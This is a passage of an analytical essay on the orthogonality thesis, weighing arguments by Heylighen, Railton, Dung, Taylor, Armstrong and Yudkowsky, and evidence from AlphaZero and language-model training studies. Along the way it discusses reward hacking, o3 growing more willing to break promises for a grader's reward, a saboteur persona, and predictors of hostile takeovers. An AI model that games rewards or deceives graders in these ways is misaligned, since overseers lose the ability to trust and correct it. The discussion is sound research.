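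Heylighen gives the fullest version of this argument. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, but his reasons, if they are right, apply to any intelligence that has to cope with the real world. By "values" he means systematic preferences of any kind, not only moral ones. In its strongest form, the argument goes as follows.

1. The real world offers far more possible actions and consequences than any physically possible computer could examine.
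2. A highly intelligent agent therefore needs a filter that selects what is relevant before it examines anything in detail.
3. Values do this filtering, because a thing is relevant only if it matters for something the agent prefers.
4. An agent acquires its knowledge through this filter, so nobody could exchange its values and leave its intelligence intact.
5. To work in situations that nobody foresaw, the filter must draw on a large and varied set of values, like those that organisms evolved and that language models absorb from human text. A single simple goal cannot replace them.
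6. For some usable goals, such as making paperclips, no highly intelligent agent could therefore exist.

Heylighen argues for something close to each of the first five steps. He comes close to the sixth when he writes that obsession with a single goal would confine an AI agent to a very small niche.

### The frame problem

The first two steps rest on what Heylighen calls the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that the name originally referred to a puzzle in logic. Suppose a programmer gives a machine two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. The machine paints a red box blue and moves it to the garden. It can deduce that the box is in the garden, but not that the box is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The programmer could add a rule for each property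 that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000 rules. Logicians have more or less solved this puzzle.

Philosophers adopted the name for the wider problem of how a thinker can tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup and any spoon in it move, but the room's temperature does not change. A robot with nearly human knowledge could not recheck everything it knows after each movement, so it needs a way to recognise what matters and consider only that. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

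Heylighen's version is about the number of possible plans. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word reply written from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10^2000 forms. Open-ended goals make planning even harder. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider many threats, such as termites, rust and earthquakes, and its remedies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wooden parts with metal ones to stop termites would give it more rust to deal with.

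It follows from these numbers that no agent can examine every plan, but a planner can pursue a single goal without doing so. If a chess program considers only the three most promising moves at each turn and looks six turns ahead, it examines 3^6 = 729 sequences instead of 30^6 = 729 million. It will sometimes miss the best move but still play well. The existence claim requires high intelligence, not perfection, so a paperclip maximiser could likewise act on the best plan it had found so far. Heylighen is right that no agent could remove all possible obstacles, but an agent can make paperclips without removing them all, as paperclip companies already do.

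### Filters for other goals

Heylighen argues for the third step, that values do the filtering, from evolution. An animal spits out a berry that tastes bitter. This reaction replaces natural selection, which would otherwise have eliminated the animals that ate poisonous fruit. The bitter taste is both a prediction that the berry will do harm and a negative judgement of it. Heylighen thinks prediction and valuation are inseparable throughout the living world. Animals' eyes, for instance, pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background.

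Heylighen thinks language models work similarly, because the plausibility of a continuation depends on both the knowledge and the values of the people who wrote the training text. A model will practically never continue "Killing innocent people is" with "a type of motor sport". If someone asked it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he says, it would not propose human bodies as raw material, even if it knew how to turn flesh into paperclips.

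Which consequences of an event are relevant depends on a goal, but the goal need not be a human one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, after a cup is moved, it matters to the task of making tea that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, and to the task of cleaning the cupboard that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A robot whose task was to make paperclips would have to select consequences by their relevance to making paperclips.

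Chess programs that learned without human games have such filters, which select for winning. If the goal were to lose its pieces as fast as possible, a program's filter would discard the best moves, and the programmer would have to train a new one. The filter therefore depends on the goal, but a good player can exist for either goal. Armstrong quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

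The same example shows the gap in the fourth step. Even if nobody could replace an agent's values and keep its intelligence, a different agent could have learned through a different filter from the start. The reader who objected to *orthogonality is expensive* adds that connecting a simple industrial control system to a clever, friendly AI might be safe, but a control system that became clever by another route might not be.

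A defender of the argument can reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. According to Heylighen, an agent in an open world needs many values that partly conflict. A person who is dieting eats freely when very hungry, and a hunter's fear stays in the background until a twig cracks. He argues that a system with only one goal would lack this flexibility and would tend to exploit loopholes in how its makers had defined that goal.

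Yudkowsky answers the charge of inflexibility by arguing that a paperclip maximiser does not need to value curiosity for its own sake to do science. It only needs to see, as its critics do, that research will lead to more paperclips. If wider interests would help it make more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser would adopt them. A maximiser with limited computing power could therefore have hundreds of habits, alarms and interests, all because they help it make paperclips. The point about loopholes concerns whether the makers get the goal they wanted, since an agent that exploits a loophole competently is still intelligent but has some other goal.

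People already use their sense of relevance to pursue goals they do not share. Armstrong observes that a gun to the head can make people work hard at almost anything without changing their intelligence, and that people have designed weapons and organised the logistics of genocide for a salary. He suggests building the same arrangement into one machine, in which a simple routine would measure progress towards goal G and punish the rest of the system when progress was too slow. By his informal test for having a goal, the whole machine would have goal G. Someone who thinks a goal belongs to whatever does the thinking would say that the machine only wants to avoid punishment, and would not accept it as an example of a system with goal G.

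Heylighen also makes two concessions that are hard to reconcile with the sixth step. He warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, for instance by competing with people for electricity, and he considers them dangerous partly because they would be intelligent. He also says language models take their goals from their users and need guardrails because some users will ask for a bomb recipe or a blackmail note. Such requests would be harmless if a model could use its knowledge only for good ends.

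### What models trained on human text can show

The fifth step relies partly on an inference from experience. The most general AI systems so far learned human values along with human knowledge, so perhaps general intelligence requires those values. A simpler explanation is that human text was the easiest large source of knowledge to obtain, and the same documents contained the values. A student who learns chemistry from a German textbook also picks up German, though chemistry does not depend on it.

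To find out whether the values are necessary, researchers would have to change them while leaving the knowledge nearly the same. Tice and colleagues did something like this with documents about well-behaved AIs, which greatly changed the models' choices but lowered their average ability by only a few percentage points. This is evidence against neutrality, since the predictors acquired leanings from their data. It is also evidence of variation, since models with the same architecture and nearly the same text ended up with very different leanings. If general ability depended closely on a particular disposition, such a large change in disposition would probably have lowered ability more.

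The experiment supports only a limited form of this inference. Tice and colleagues report general ability scores for the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the models trained on alignment documents, but not for the model trained on misalignment documents. They therefore measured how much general ability a model loses when it is made to behave better, while a defender of the existence claim would most like to know how much it loses when it is made to behave worse. All the models, including the one trained on misalignment documents, were also trained mostly on ordinary human text, so none of them lacked what Heylighen considers essential.

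The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the largest commercial ones. They could not use tools or carry out long tasks, so the researchers could not test whether the models would pursue a goal over time. A model that picks the power-seeking answer in a quiz doesn't necessarily have power as a final goal. Dispositions might also be more closely tied to ability in larger models, and Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pre-training increases with model size.

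Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence from a larger model, OpenAI's o3. Over a training run that aimed only at capabilities, o3 became much more willing to break a promise when it believed that a grader would reward this. One ordinary human value weakened as the model was trained for ability, though this is a single disposition and the model had still learned from human text. We can't learn much about superintelligence from either experiment. But denying the existence claim requires values and ability to be tied together in every possible design, and these results suggest that the tie is fairly loose even in the family of designs that inspired the argument.

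### Whether a mind could do without ethics

Another reason to think that values and intelligence are connected is the way children learn, which the philosopher Peter Railton discusses in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). Infants seem to acquire ethical understanding with the same abilities they use to learn everything else. To predict the people around them, they have to represent what others want and believe, from points of view other than their own. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. If engineers could add ethics to a finished intelligence, they could presumably also remove it without loss. But if both kinds of learning depend on the same abilities, Railton suggests, responsiveness to ethics could be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without seriously impairing the rest.

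Railton supports this with research on psychopathy. Psychopaths tend to have problems with attention and impulse control, and they are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others, so they struggle to keep to long-term plans. Manipulative, "Machiavellian" people challenge his view because they can be intelligent and successful. He replies that they exploit a community of people who share knowledge, which is easier than building one. Self-driving cars that pool their data, for example, should learn to drive more safely than cars that each use their data to gain an advantage over the others.

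In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that Railton is suggesting what tends to happen when a system learns, not claiming that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's suggestion is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though if true it would weaken the argument for catastrophic risk. Dung also replies that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. It would then have no motive to revise its goal, since doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

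This reply does not fully answer Railton. He defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity to detect ethical features and respond appropriately to them, so his suggestion covers motivation too. The evidence is the weaker part of his case. An inner ear infection can damage both hearing and balance, but it doesn't follow that hearing requires balance. Similarly, one disturbance of a child's development might impair both conscience and self-control even if neither requires the other.

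Agents that cooperate only for gain can also get the benefits of cooperation. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. A thousand copies of the same paperclip maximiser would share a goal, so they could pool their data as freely as Railton's cars without caring about anyone else. Railton himself says that agents could keep to agreements without human-like feelings, and he cites corporations as an example of capable agents with aims of their own.

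Some philosophers hold a strong form of moral internalism, according to which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. About 41% of the metaethics specialists who answered a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism. If the strong form is true, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems to follow that the superintelligence would be moral. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a genuine moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it was not really making a moral judgement, but this makes no difference to the machine's ability to plan.

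Dung also says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Reinforcement learning so far suggests the opposite, since developers can train systems to maximise almost any reward, including a badly specified one. In one video game, a system learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points. But video games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems from an equally wide variety of rewards. If it could not, the abilities that make a system superintelligent would limit the goals it could have, at least among systems trained this way.

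### Competition between goals

A different argument is that agents with trivial goals would lose out to other agents. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, develops this idea from the writings of the philosopher Nick Land. A paperclip maximiser has to keep applying the concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly. All this takes resources, so the post predicts that the agents that survive will increasingly value intelligence for its own sake.

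Even a small handicap could be decisive if competition lasted long enough. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a rival start with equal resources, and the maximiser's grow by 9.9% a year while the rival's grow by 10%. After 1,000 years, the maximiser would have about 40% as much as its rival. After 10,000 years, it would have about 1/9,000 as much.

The post concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It disputes the expectation that training, competition and self-modification would leave such goals in place. If keeping an odd goal really does put an agent at a disadvantage, that would count against the claim that such goals carry no extra disadvantage. It would not refute the existence claim, because an agent that eventually loses a competition still existed.

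Competition also may not have this result. A paperclip maximiser that won early could suppress its rivals. The post treats this as its most serious difficulty and replies that permanent control would require great intelligence. But the maximiser could develop that intelligence as a means to more paperclips. It would also have a reason to keep its goal. Yudkowsky compares it to Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. One reader of the post doubts that selection favours intelligence at all, since ants are very successful. The reader suggests that large numbers of simple AI agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete very intelligent ones.

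The post also conflicts with Heylighen's account. According to the post, the final winners will pursue neither human morality nor paperclips, whereas Heylighen thinks human values are part of what makes language models intelligent. If intelligence does rule out some goals, critics of the orthogonality thesis do not yet agree on which ones.

Jessica Taylor takes a more moderate position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, which says that intelligence and goals are related but that neither determines the other. An animal that cannot do mathematics, for example, cannot value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Taylor interprets the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as the claim that the shortest program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal should be about as long as the code for the intelligence plus the code for the goal. Taylor rejects this, partly because an agent's values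 depend on concepts that change as it learns. But agents like the paperclip maximiser still seem possible to Taylor, and for that goal the existence claim requires only that such an agent be possible.

### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong lists what he thinks anyone who denies the existence claim must believe about at least one usable goal G:

1. No efficient program that could run in the real world has goal G.
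2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design such a program.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
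7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the fourth, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. People can organise themselves to make almost anything if the reward or threat is large enough.

A critic can avoid the fourth claim, though. Armstrong treats the society as an agent with goal G. But if a nation makes paperclips because a powerful enemy will otherwise destroy it, its final goal is to survive, and its citizens still rely on human values to decide what is relevant. Heylighen could accept that such a nation would make many paperclips. Most of the other claims do follow from the first, because anyone who believes that a machine is impossible already believes that nobody could design, train or evolve it. The list shows how much the denial covers but adds little independent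 evidence against it.

Anyone who denies the existence claim must also reject the oracle argument. The inherited dispositions of language models help with this, because they make one kind of predictor a poor substitute for an oracle. But this would refute the existence claim only if such dispositions affected every predictor that could be built, and other obstacles ruled out agents that don't use a separate predictor.

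### Agents with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky's most direct reply to claims about what all minds must value is to specify exceptions. Researchers have written formulas for ideal agents into which any utility function can be inserted, so the same formula can describe an agent that maximises worthwhile happiness or one that maximises paperclips. The ideal agent AIXI allows a similar choice, though only among reward signals. Any argument that every possible mind must end up with certain values is wrong about these agents.

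The simplest formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves, which leaves open whether self-reflection would force an agent towards particular goals. Later work describes agents that can reason about their own design and still keep whatever goal they started with. By early 2017, the computing time of the best such design was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it reasoned about. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 10 takes about 10^308. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to value conscious life must think researchers could make such designs efficient for protecting conscious life but not for making paperclips.

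Critics can accept that challenge, because Heylighen's argument starts from limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power needs no filter, since it could examine all 10^88 chess sequences. Such an agent can have any goal, but that is little evidence that agents that need filters can too. Similarly, anyone with unlimited computing power can break two ordinary ciphers by trying every key, but with limited power one may be easy to break and the other practically impossible.

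Armstrong tries to bridge this gap by imagining an unlimited designer of real machines. But he has to assume that the designer would succeed, and the critic claims that for some goals no such machine exists. Christiano took seriously the possibility of failure in limited systems. As Yudkowsky reports his view, perhaps only some goals can stay stable when powerful systems reflect on themselves, for instance because developers can adequately supervise only goals about a system's own sensory data. Human-friendly goals might then be impossible.

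Yudkowsky also appeals to the number of possible minds. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, and a claim that no mind has some property could be wrong about any one of them. He acknowledges that this argument is very general. It seems to apply equally well to programs that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but Alan Turing proved that no such program exists. So a large number of candidates is a reason to expect an example only if nothing rules the property out.

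His better argument for limited agents compares a paperclip maximiser with people who make paperclips for pay. Those people would already have the knowledge and methods that the maximiser needs, including the filters. Both have limited computing power, so the objection to AIXI does not apply. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that wanting paperclips for their own sake interferes with the calculation in a way that being paid for them does not.

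### What would vindicate the in-principle reading

The most conclusive finding would be a theorem that no physically possible program could have a particular usable final goal and still do well on a wide enough range of tasks. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world. Their theorem has the right form, because it derives a fact about an agent's internal structure from its abilities. But it is about knowledge, and it assumes an agent that will pursue any of a large set of goals on request. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem that excludes a final goal.

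Without a theorem, the best evidence would come from experiments based on Yudkowsky's comparison. Researchers would train pairs of agents, one that wants a result for its own sake and one that produces it in exchange for something else it wants. They would repeat this with ordinary and strange goals of similar difficulty, at several levels of general ability. Suppose that, as their ability rises, agents that make paperclips in exchange for something else succeed at 60%, 80% and 95% of their tasks, while those that want paperclips succeed at 58%, 60% and 61%. If agents that want to help people did as well as agents that help in exchange for something else, something about the paperclip goal would seem to limit intelligence. If the agents that want paperclips instead scored 58%, 78% and 93%, that would suggest the goal reduces performance only slightly, which is compatible with the existence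 claim.

Researchers would have to test very different designs, including systems that learned without human text, for example from simulated worlds or from records of machines pursuing unusual goals. If only language models reached a limit, human text could be the cause. Researchers would also have to check that the agents had the goals in question, which is difficult with present methods.

Even then, a series of failures could not prove that no design would work. Inventors' failures to build a perpetual-motion machine became much stronger evidence that it was impossible once physicists could explain them by the conservation of energy. The in-principle reading would need a similar explanation of why wanting paperclips makes a mind less capable, one that applies even to minds that had never learned from people.

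## The argument that they count only against clean separation

Heylighen objects that the orthogonality thesis assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. On the practical reading, this objection is aimed at the wrong claim. Only the separation assumption requires intelligence and values to be separable within one system, and one can accept the existence claim without it. A measure of how much a goal adds to the resources an intelligent agent needs helps make this precise.

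### The extra cost of a goal

Let R(G, k) be the smallest amount of resources, such as computing power, with which any possible design could reach capability k with final goal G. Let P(G, k) be the smallest amount with which an agent could reach the same capability and pursue G only because someone pays for it. The extra cost of having the goal is then

C(G, k) = R(G, k) − P(G, k).

Subtracting P removes the difficulty of G itself. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants a scrambled numerical summary of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. No one could arrange this, whatever they were paid, so the agent's failure would not be evidence that C is above zero.

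If C is infinite for some usable goal at a high level of capability, no highly intelligent agent can have that goal, and the existence claim fails for that goal. The no-extra-cost claim fails if C is above zero for a usable goal, although Yudkowsky was willing to ignore a loss of about 5%. The separation assumption fails if no single component serves all goals, which can happen even if C is zero for every goal. Similarly, a locksmith may be able to cut a key for any lock in a city at the same low price even if no master key exists.

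R is a minimum over all possible designs, so the resources any one method needs give only an upper bound on it. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips for pay needs at least 100 units of resources, and developers who adapt a language model to have paperclips as its final goal need 160. C is then at most 60. If someone later finds a design that needs 103 units, C is at most 3. Failures with language models, however many resources they used, could never establish that C is above zero, because an untried design might need fewer. This is the main reason to prefer the practical reading, though it also makes the existence claim very hard to refute by experiment.

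A success is more informative when the model loses little general ability. Tice and colleagues did not report how much general ability a model loses when training makes it behave worse, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas into three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One persona was a saboteur that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice, and another put the flourishing of humanity above everything else.

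For each persona, Maiya and colleagues wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to favor those answers over its own. They then trained the smaller model on 12,000 texts in which it had described itself or talked to itself in character. They report that this training had little or no effect on common tests of general ability.

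The training also overrode much of what the three models had inherited. For each model, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how readily the model expressed them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after the models had learned the same personas.

For these personas, at this scale, the penalty for changing a model's character seems to be small. But a model that gives malicious advice may have no final goal of causing harm, and an 8-billion-parameter model is far less capable than a superintelligence. The result therefore gives a low upper bound on a quantity only loosely related to C, at a low value of k.

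### Chess, shogi and Go

Game-playing programs are a clearer case of agents that exist for several goals without a shared component. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a program, AlphaZero, to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It was given only the rules, began with random moves, and learned by playing against itself.

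AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move, along with a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. After each practice game, training moves v towards the actual result, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. The program uses the network's outputs to decide which continuations to search. The network has therefore mostly learned how good positions are for winning, so removing the objective would also remove the skill.

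Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. After 700,000 training steps, the chess version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. The shogi version lost 8 of 100 against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and the Go version beat an earlier champion by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

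A critic might object that chess and Go have different boards and moves as well as different ways to win. The chess network may fail at Go because it was never trained on Go. A better test would change only the objective.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, studied a case like this among nine variants of chess. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. It is a draw in ordinary chess, but in one variant the player who forces it wins. The board, pieces and legal moves are the same in both games. Suppose White can force stalemate but nothing better. The position is worth 0 in ordinary chess and 1 in the variant. A planner whose goal was to win the variant, but which relied on an accurate network for ordinary chess, would rate this position the same as any other draw.

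The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each variant, with the same settings and a million training steps. They thought it reasonable to assume that the resulting players were about equally strong, though they had no outside opponents to test them against. If they were right, changing the objective required little or no extra training to reach similar strength, even though each objective needed its own network.

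These programs have goals only in a thin sense, though they pass Armstrong's informal test because they play toward a win from very different positions. They are not generally intelligent, so they cannot prove the existence claim, but they prove that the separation assumption can fail for a family of agents in which every member exists and none is unusually hard to make.

### What it costs to be able to switch goals

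AlphaZero does have one part that serves every objective equally well, the rules that determine where each move leads. With unlimited computing power, a program could use the rules alone to search every game to its end, and a programmer could make it play for stalemate by changing one line of code. The network makes such a search unnecessary. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero needed so few because its network had learned which ones matter for winning.

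Beren's "Orthogonality is Expensive" generalises this trade-off between planning each decision afresh and training a network in advance. Suppose a planner uses 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a network takes 1,000,000 units to train for one goal and then uses 1 unit per decision. Over ten million decisions for the same goal, the planner uses 10 billion units and the network 11 million, about 900 times less. But if the goal changes every 500 decisions, the planner uses 500,000 units per goal and the network more than 1,000,000. The network uses less computation only if it keeps the same goal for more than about 1,000 decisions.

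Designers can save more by letting the network ignore facts that don't matter for its goal. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has to learn for itself what its moves lead to. It is trained to predict the reward, the eventual result and the move that a search would choose, but not what the board or screen will look like next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model can be small and still be good enough for a restricted set of plans and goals, even if it would be a poor model of the environment in general. In MuZero, even the part that predicts consequences is specialised for one objective.

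How much data a goal-neutral predictor needs depends on the environment it has to predict. The gap that Jin and colleagues proved between preparing for every goal and preparing for one applies to environments without special structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, found no such gap in environments where d known features describe each state and action, and the chance of each next state is a weighted sum of those features. The data needed grows as d² whether or not the agent knows its goal in advance, because in the worst case it has to explore everything anyway. This guarantee covers only goals whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

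The number of practice runs needed can become enormous under the weaker assumption that only the value of each action under the best plan is a weighted sum of the features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves a hardness result for this case. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) describes the result as showing that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If the number doubled with each step, a 50-step plan would require about 10^15 runs.

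None of these drawbacks is part of C, because a paperclip maximiser only ever needs one goal. Beren distinguishes being able to design an agent for any goal from building one that can switch goals while it runs, and says that the argument concerns only switching. Since the existence claim is only about design, a defender can accept everything Beren says about the drawbacks of full separability without conceding anything.

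A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would still need some of this flexibility, because it would have to mine ore, negotiate with suppliers and repair machines. A separate network for each task would duplicate what the tasks have in common, so the maximiser would devote resources to knowledge it can reuse. But any other agent with the same range of abilities would need the same resources, including one that made paperclips for pay, so these resources count towards P and cancel out of C.

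### Agents that do not divide into beliefs and values

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is a more general objection to separability. It holds that intelligence influences goals without determining them. If this is right, an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

Taylor argues that an observer cannot always tell an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose plan X earns 3 points if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, while plan Y earns 2 points if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. An agent that puts the chance of rain at one half gives X an expected value of 1.5 and Y an expected value of 1. A second agent puts the chance of rain at two thirds but cares only half as much about points earned in the rain. For this agent, X is worth 1 and Y is worth two thirds. Both agents value X one and a half times as much as Y, and they would make the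 same choice between any two plans of this kind.

This is a good reason not to infer an agent's goal directly from its choices. It is a weaker reason to think that agents have no separate parts, because a programmer who wrote the second agent could point to the separate lines that contain its probability and its values. If it rains on half of all days, only the first agent's probability is accurate.

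Taylor has a better argument, based on changes in concepts. Scientists in the eighteenth century believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Imagine a machine built then with the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible inside a house. When the machine learns that no such fluid exists, it could try to maximise the temperature of the air, the total energy in the building or the comfort of the people in it. These aims conflict, and the original goal doesn't settle which one to adopt. The machine's values have to change because its beliefs improved. A paperclip maximiser might similarly have to decide whether a clip a few atoms wide still counts.

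Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts, and would drop the argument if someone found one. Taylor also guesses that goals are nearly "diagonal", meaning that all agents would approach almost the same goals as they became more intelligent. Taylor's guess is about 3 degrees off diagonal, but Taylor admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

The caloric machine is a problem for anyone who wants to fix an agent's goal first and increase its intelligence later. It is less of a problem for the existence claim, because a designer who already had the mature concepts could use them to define the goal from the start. How it affects C is uncertain. People making paperclips for aliens would also have to find out what the aliens count as a paperclip, so the paid agent faces part of the same difficulty. But the paid agent could ask the aliens, while an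 agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would have nobody to ask. Any extra work this causes would count against the no-extra-cost claim.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues is some evidence that one part of an intelligent agent, its knowledge of what each action leads to, separates from its goals. However, the theorem does not answer the argument from caloric, because it starts from a fixed list of states and so assumes that the agents never revise the concepts they use to describe the world.

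### Three repairs to the oracle argument

If language models are not goal-neutral, Armstrong's argument does not work with a language model as the oracle. A defender could repair it by assuming an ideal predictor, training a new predictor for each goal, or correcting the predictor's bias in the wrapper.

If a predictor is ideal, meaning accurate about every action, the 2ε bound guarantees that it serves every goal almost equally well. Small, closed worlds have ideal predictors of a kind. The rules of chess, for example, give the immediate result of any move perfectly, whether the player wants to win or lose. With an ideal predictor, Armstrong's argument works as written, but it no longer applies to the predictors that people make. It also assumes something that critics such as Heylighen dispute, that a system with limited resources could be that accurate without values of its own. Armstrong's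 challenge is that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must deny that oracles are possible. This still has force against someone who rejects the existence claim, but much less against someone who rejects only the buildability claim, since that person can say that oracles are possible but that developers have no way to make one.

Researchers can train a new predictor for each goal, as they did for chess, shogi and Go. If one predictor is biased against a goal, they can train another specifically for that goal. But without a predictor shared across goals, the oracle argument no longer covers every goal at once. Success with chess shows only that the approach works for chess, and the case for an untried goal rests on its resemblance to goals that have worked.

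The training method can still be shared, as it was in AlphaZero, but a method may have limits too. AlphaZero receives an exact score at the end of every game and can play millions of games. No one could give a machine millions of scored attempts at keeping a civilisation happy for a thousand years. People paid to achieve that goal would also lack practice, but they could understand the instruction and start work. A machine that acquires goals only through scores might never acquire this one. With that method, giving the machine the goal would be a further difficulty, beyond that of achieving it.

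If a predictor underestimates every hostile takeover's chance of success by 0.15, the wrapper can add 0.15 to each of those forecasts. The predictor stays as it is and serves every goal. But somebody has to know the size of the bias and which forecasts it affects. If they add 0.15 to forecasts that were already correct, those forecasts become too high.

They could estimate the bias from past cases. With 100 takeovers, about half of them successful, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05, and with 400 by about 0.025. But an action that no one has tried has no past cases. In Armstrong's construction, the wrapper is also only as capable as a human, so it may not be able to tell where a superhuman predictor goes wrong.

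Even a perfect understanding of a predictor's errors is not always enough to correct them. Suppose one ruthless plan would succeed 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and the predictor gives 10% for both. No formula applied to the predictor's estimates can distinguish the plans, because the estimates are identical, so the wrapper would need information from another source.

A wrapper that has no information about the bias can be cautious instead. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and an Atari game. The agents' learned models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate different ways of playing, and their accuracy fell as play differed more from the play that produced the training data. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search favours moves its network already rates highly, which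 tend to be moves the model predicts better. This protects it from some bad forecasts but also limits how far planning can improve its play. An agent with an unusual goal may need the unfamiliar actions that such a wrapper avoids.

Combining the repairs may work better than using any one of them alone. Developers could retrain a predictor where its errors are largest and correct the remaining errors in the wrapper. But the more they adapt the predictor to a particular goal, the less they can claim that one component serves every goal.

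The orthogonality thesis does not depend on these repairs succeeding. Armstrong has other constructions that do not need a neutral predictor, and one of them uses an AI's own values. An AI that loves people might agree to work towards goal G for a day in return for something it values highly. Its makers could switch it off that evening and make the same offer to a fresh copy the next morning. Over many days the series of copies would pursue G, although no copy wanted it. Armstrong admits that such tricks may fail, depending on how the AI is set up, and a copy that guessed what was going on would have no reason to cooperate.

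### When a practical obstacle becomes one of principle

Inherited dispositions would threaten the existence claim if they were part of a more general pattern in which C, for some goals, grew without limit as capability increased. C would also have to grow fast compared with the cost of capability itself. Suppose that P, the cost for a paid agent, is 10^k units at level k. If C is always 5% of P, it grows without limit, but an agent that wants G never needs more than 5% extra compared with its paid counterpart.

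If C is instead 10^(2k), more resources widen the gap. With 10^12 units, the paid agent reaches level 12 and the agent that wants G stops just short of level 6. With 10^24 units, they reach level 24 and just short of level 12. C is finite at every level, so a mathematician could still say that an agent with goal G exists at each one. But the resources that any agent could ever reach are finite. If the limit were 10^12 units, no physically possible agent with goal G could reach level 6, while agents with other goals could reach level 12. For the physical world, this would be as bad for the existence claim as an infinite C.

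Some evidence for this comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which reports that the pull back towards pre-training behaviour becomes stronger as models get larger and learn from more data. If the trend continued, developers would find it increasingly hard to give a language model a goal that its training text works against. However, the paper leaves a quantitative study of how the effect changes with model size to future work. The pull also comes from the pre-training data, which developers can change, as Tice and colleagues did by adding documents. The difficulty would therefore grow only for developers who keep the same text and try to undo its effects afterwards, which makes it a problem with that procedure.

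Changes in concepts are a more plausible source of growth in C, since they could affect any agent that learns. If each major revision of an agent's concepts had a 1% chance of altering its goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. If more intelligent agents go through more revisions, they have to do more to protect their goals. But they are also better at protecting them, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even if the protection failed, the result would usually be an intelligent agent with a different goal. That leaves open whether someone could build an agent that starts with the mature concepts.

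So far, researchers have found dispositions in one family of systems, and those dispositions have often changed when the training changed. Researchers have not found rapid growth in C across different designs. The table shows how these findings affect each of the four claims.

| Claim | What would refute it | What inherited dispositions do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | C is infinite, or beyond all physically available resources, for some usable goal | Leave it standing, because they concern only some of the possible designs |
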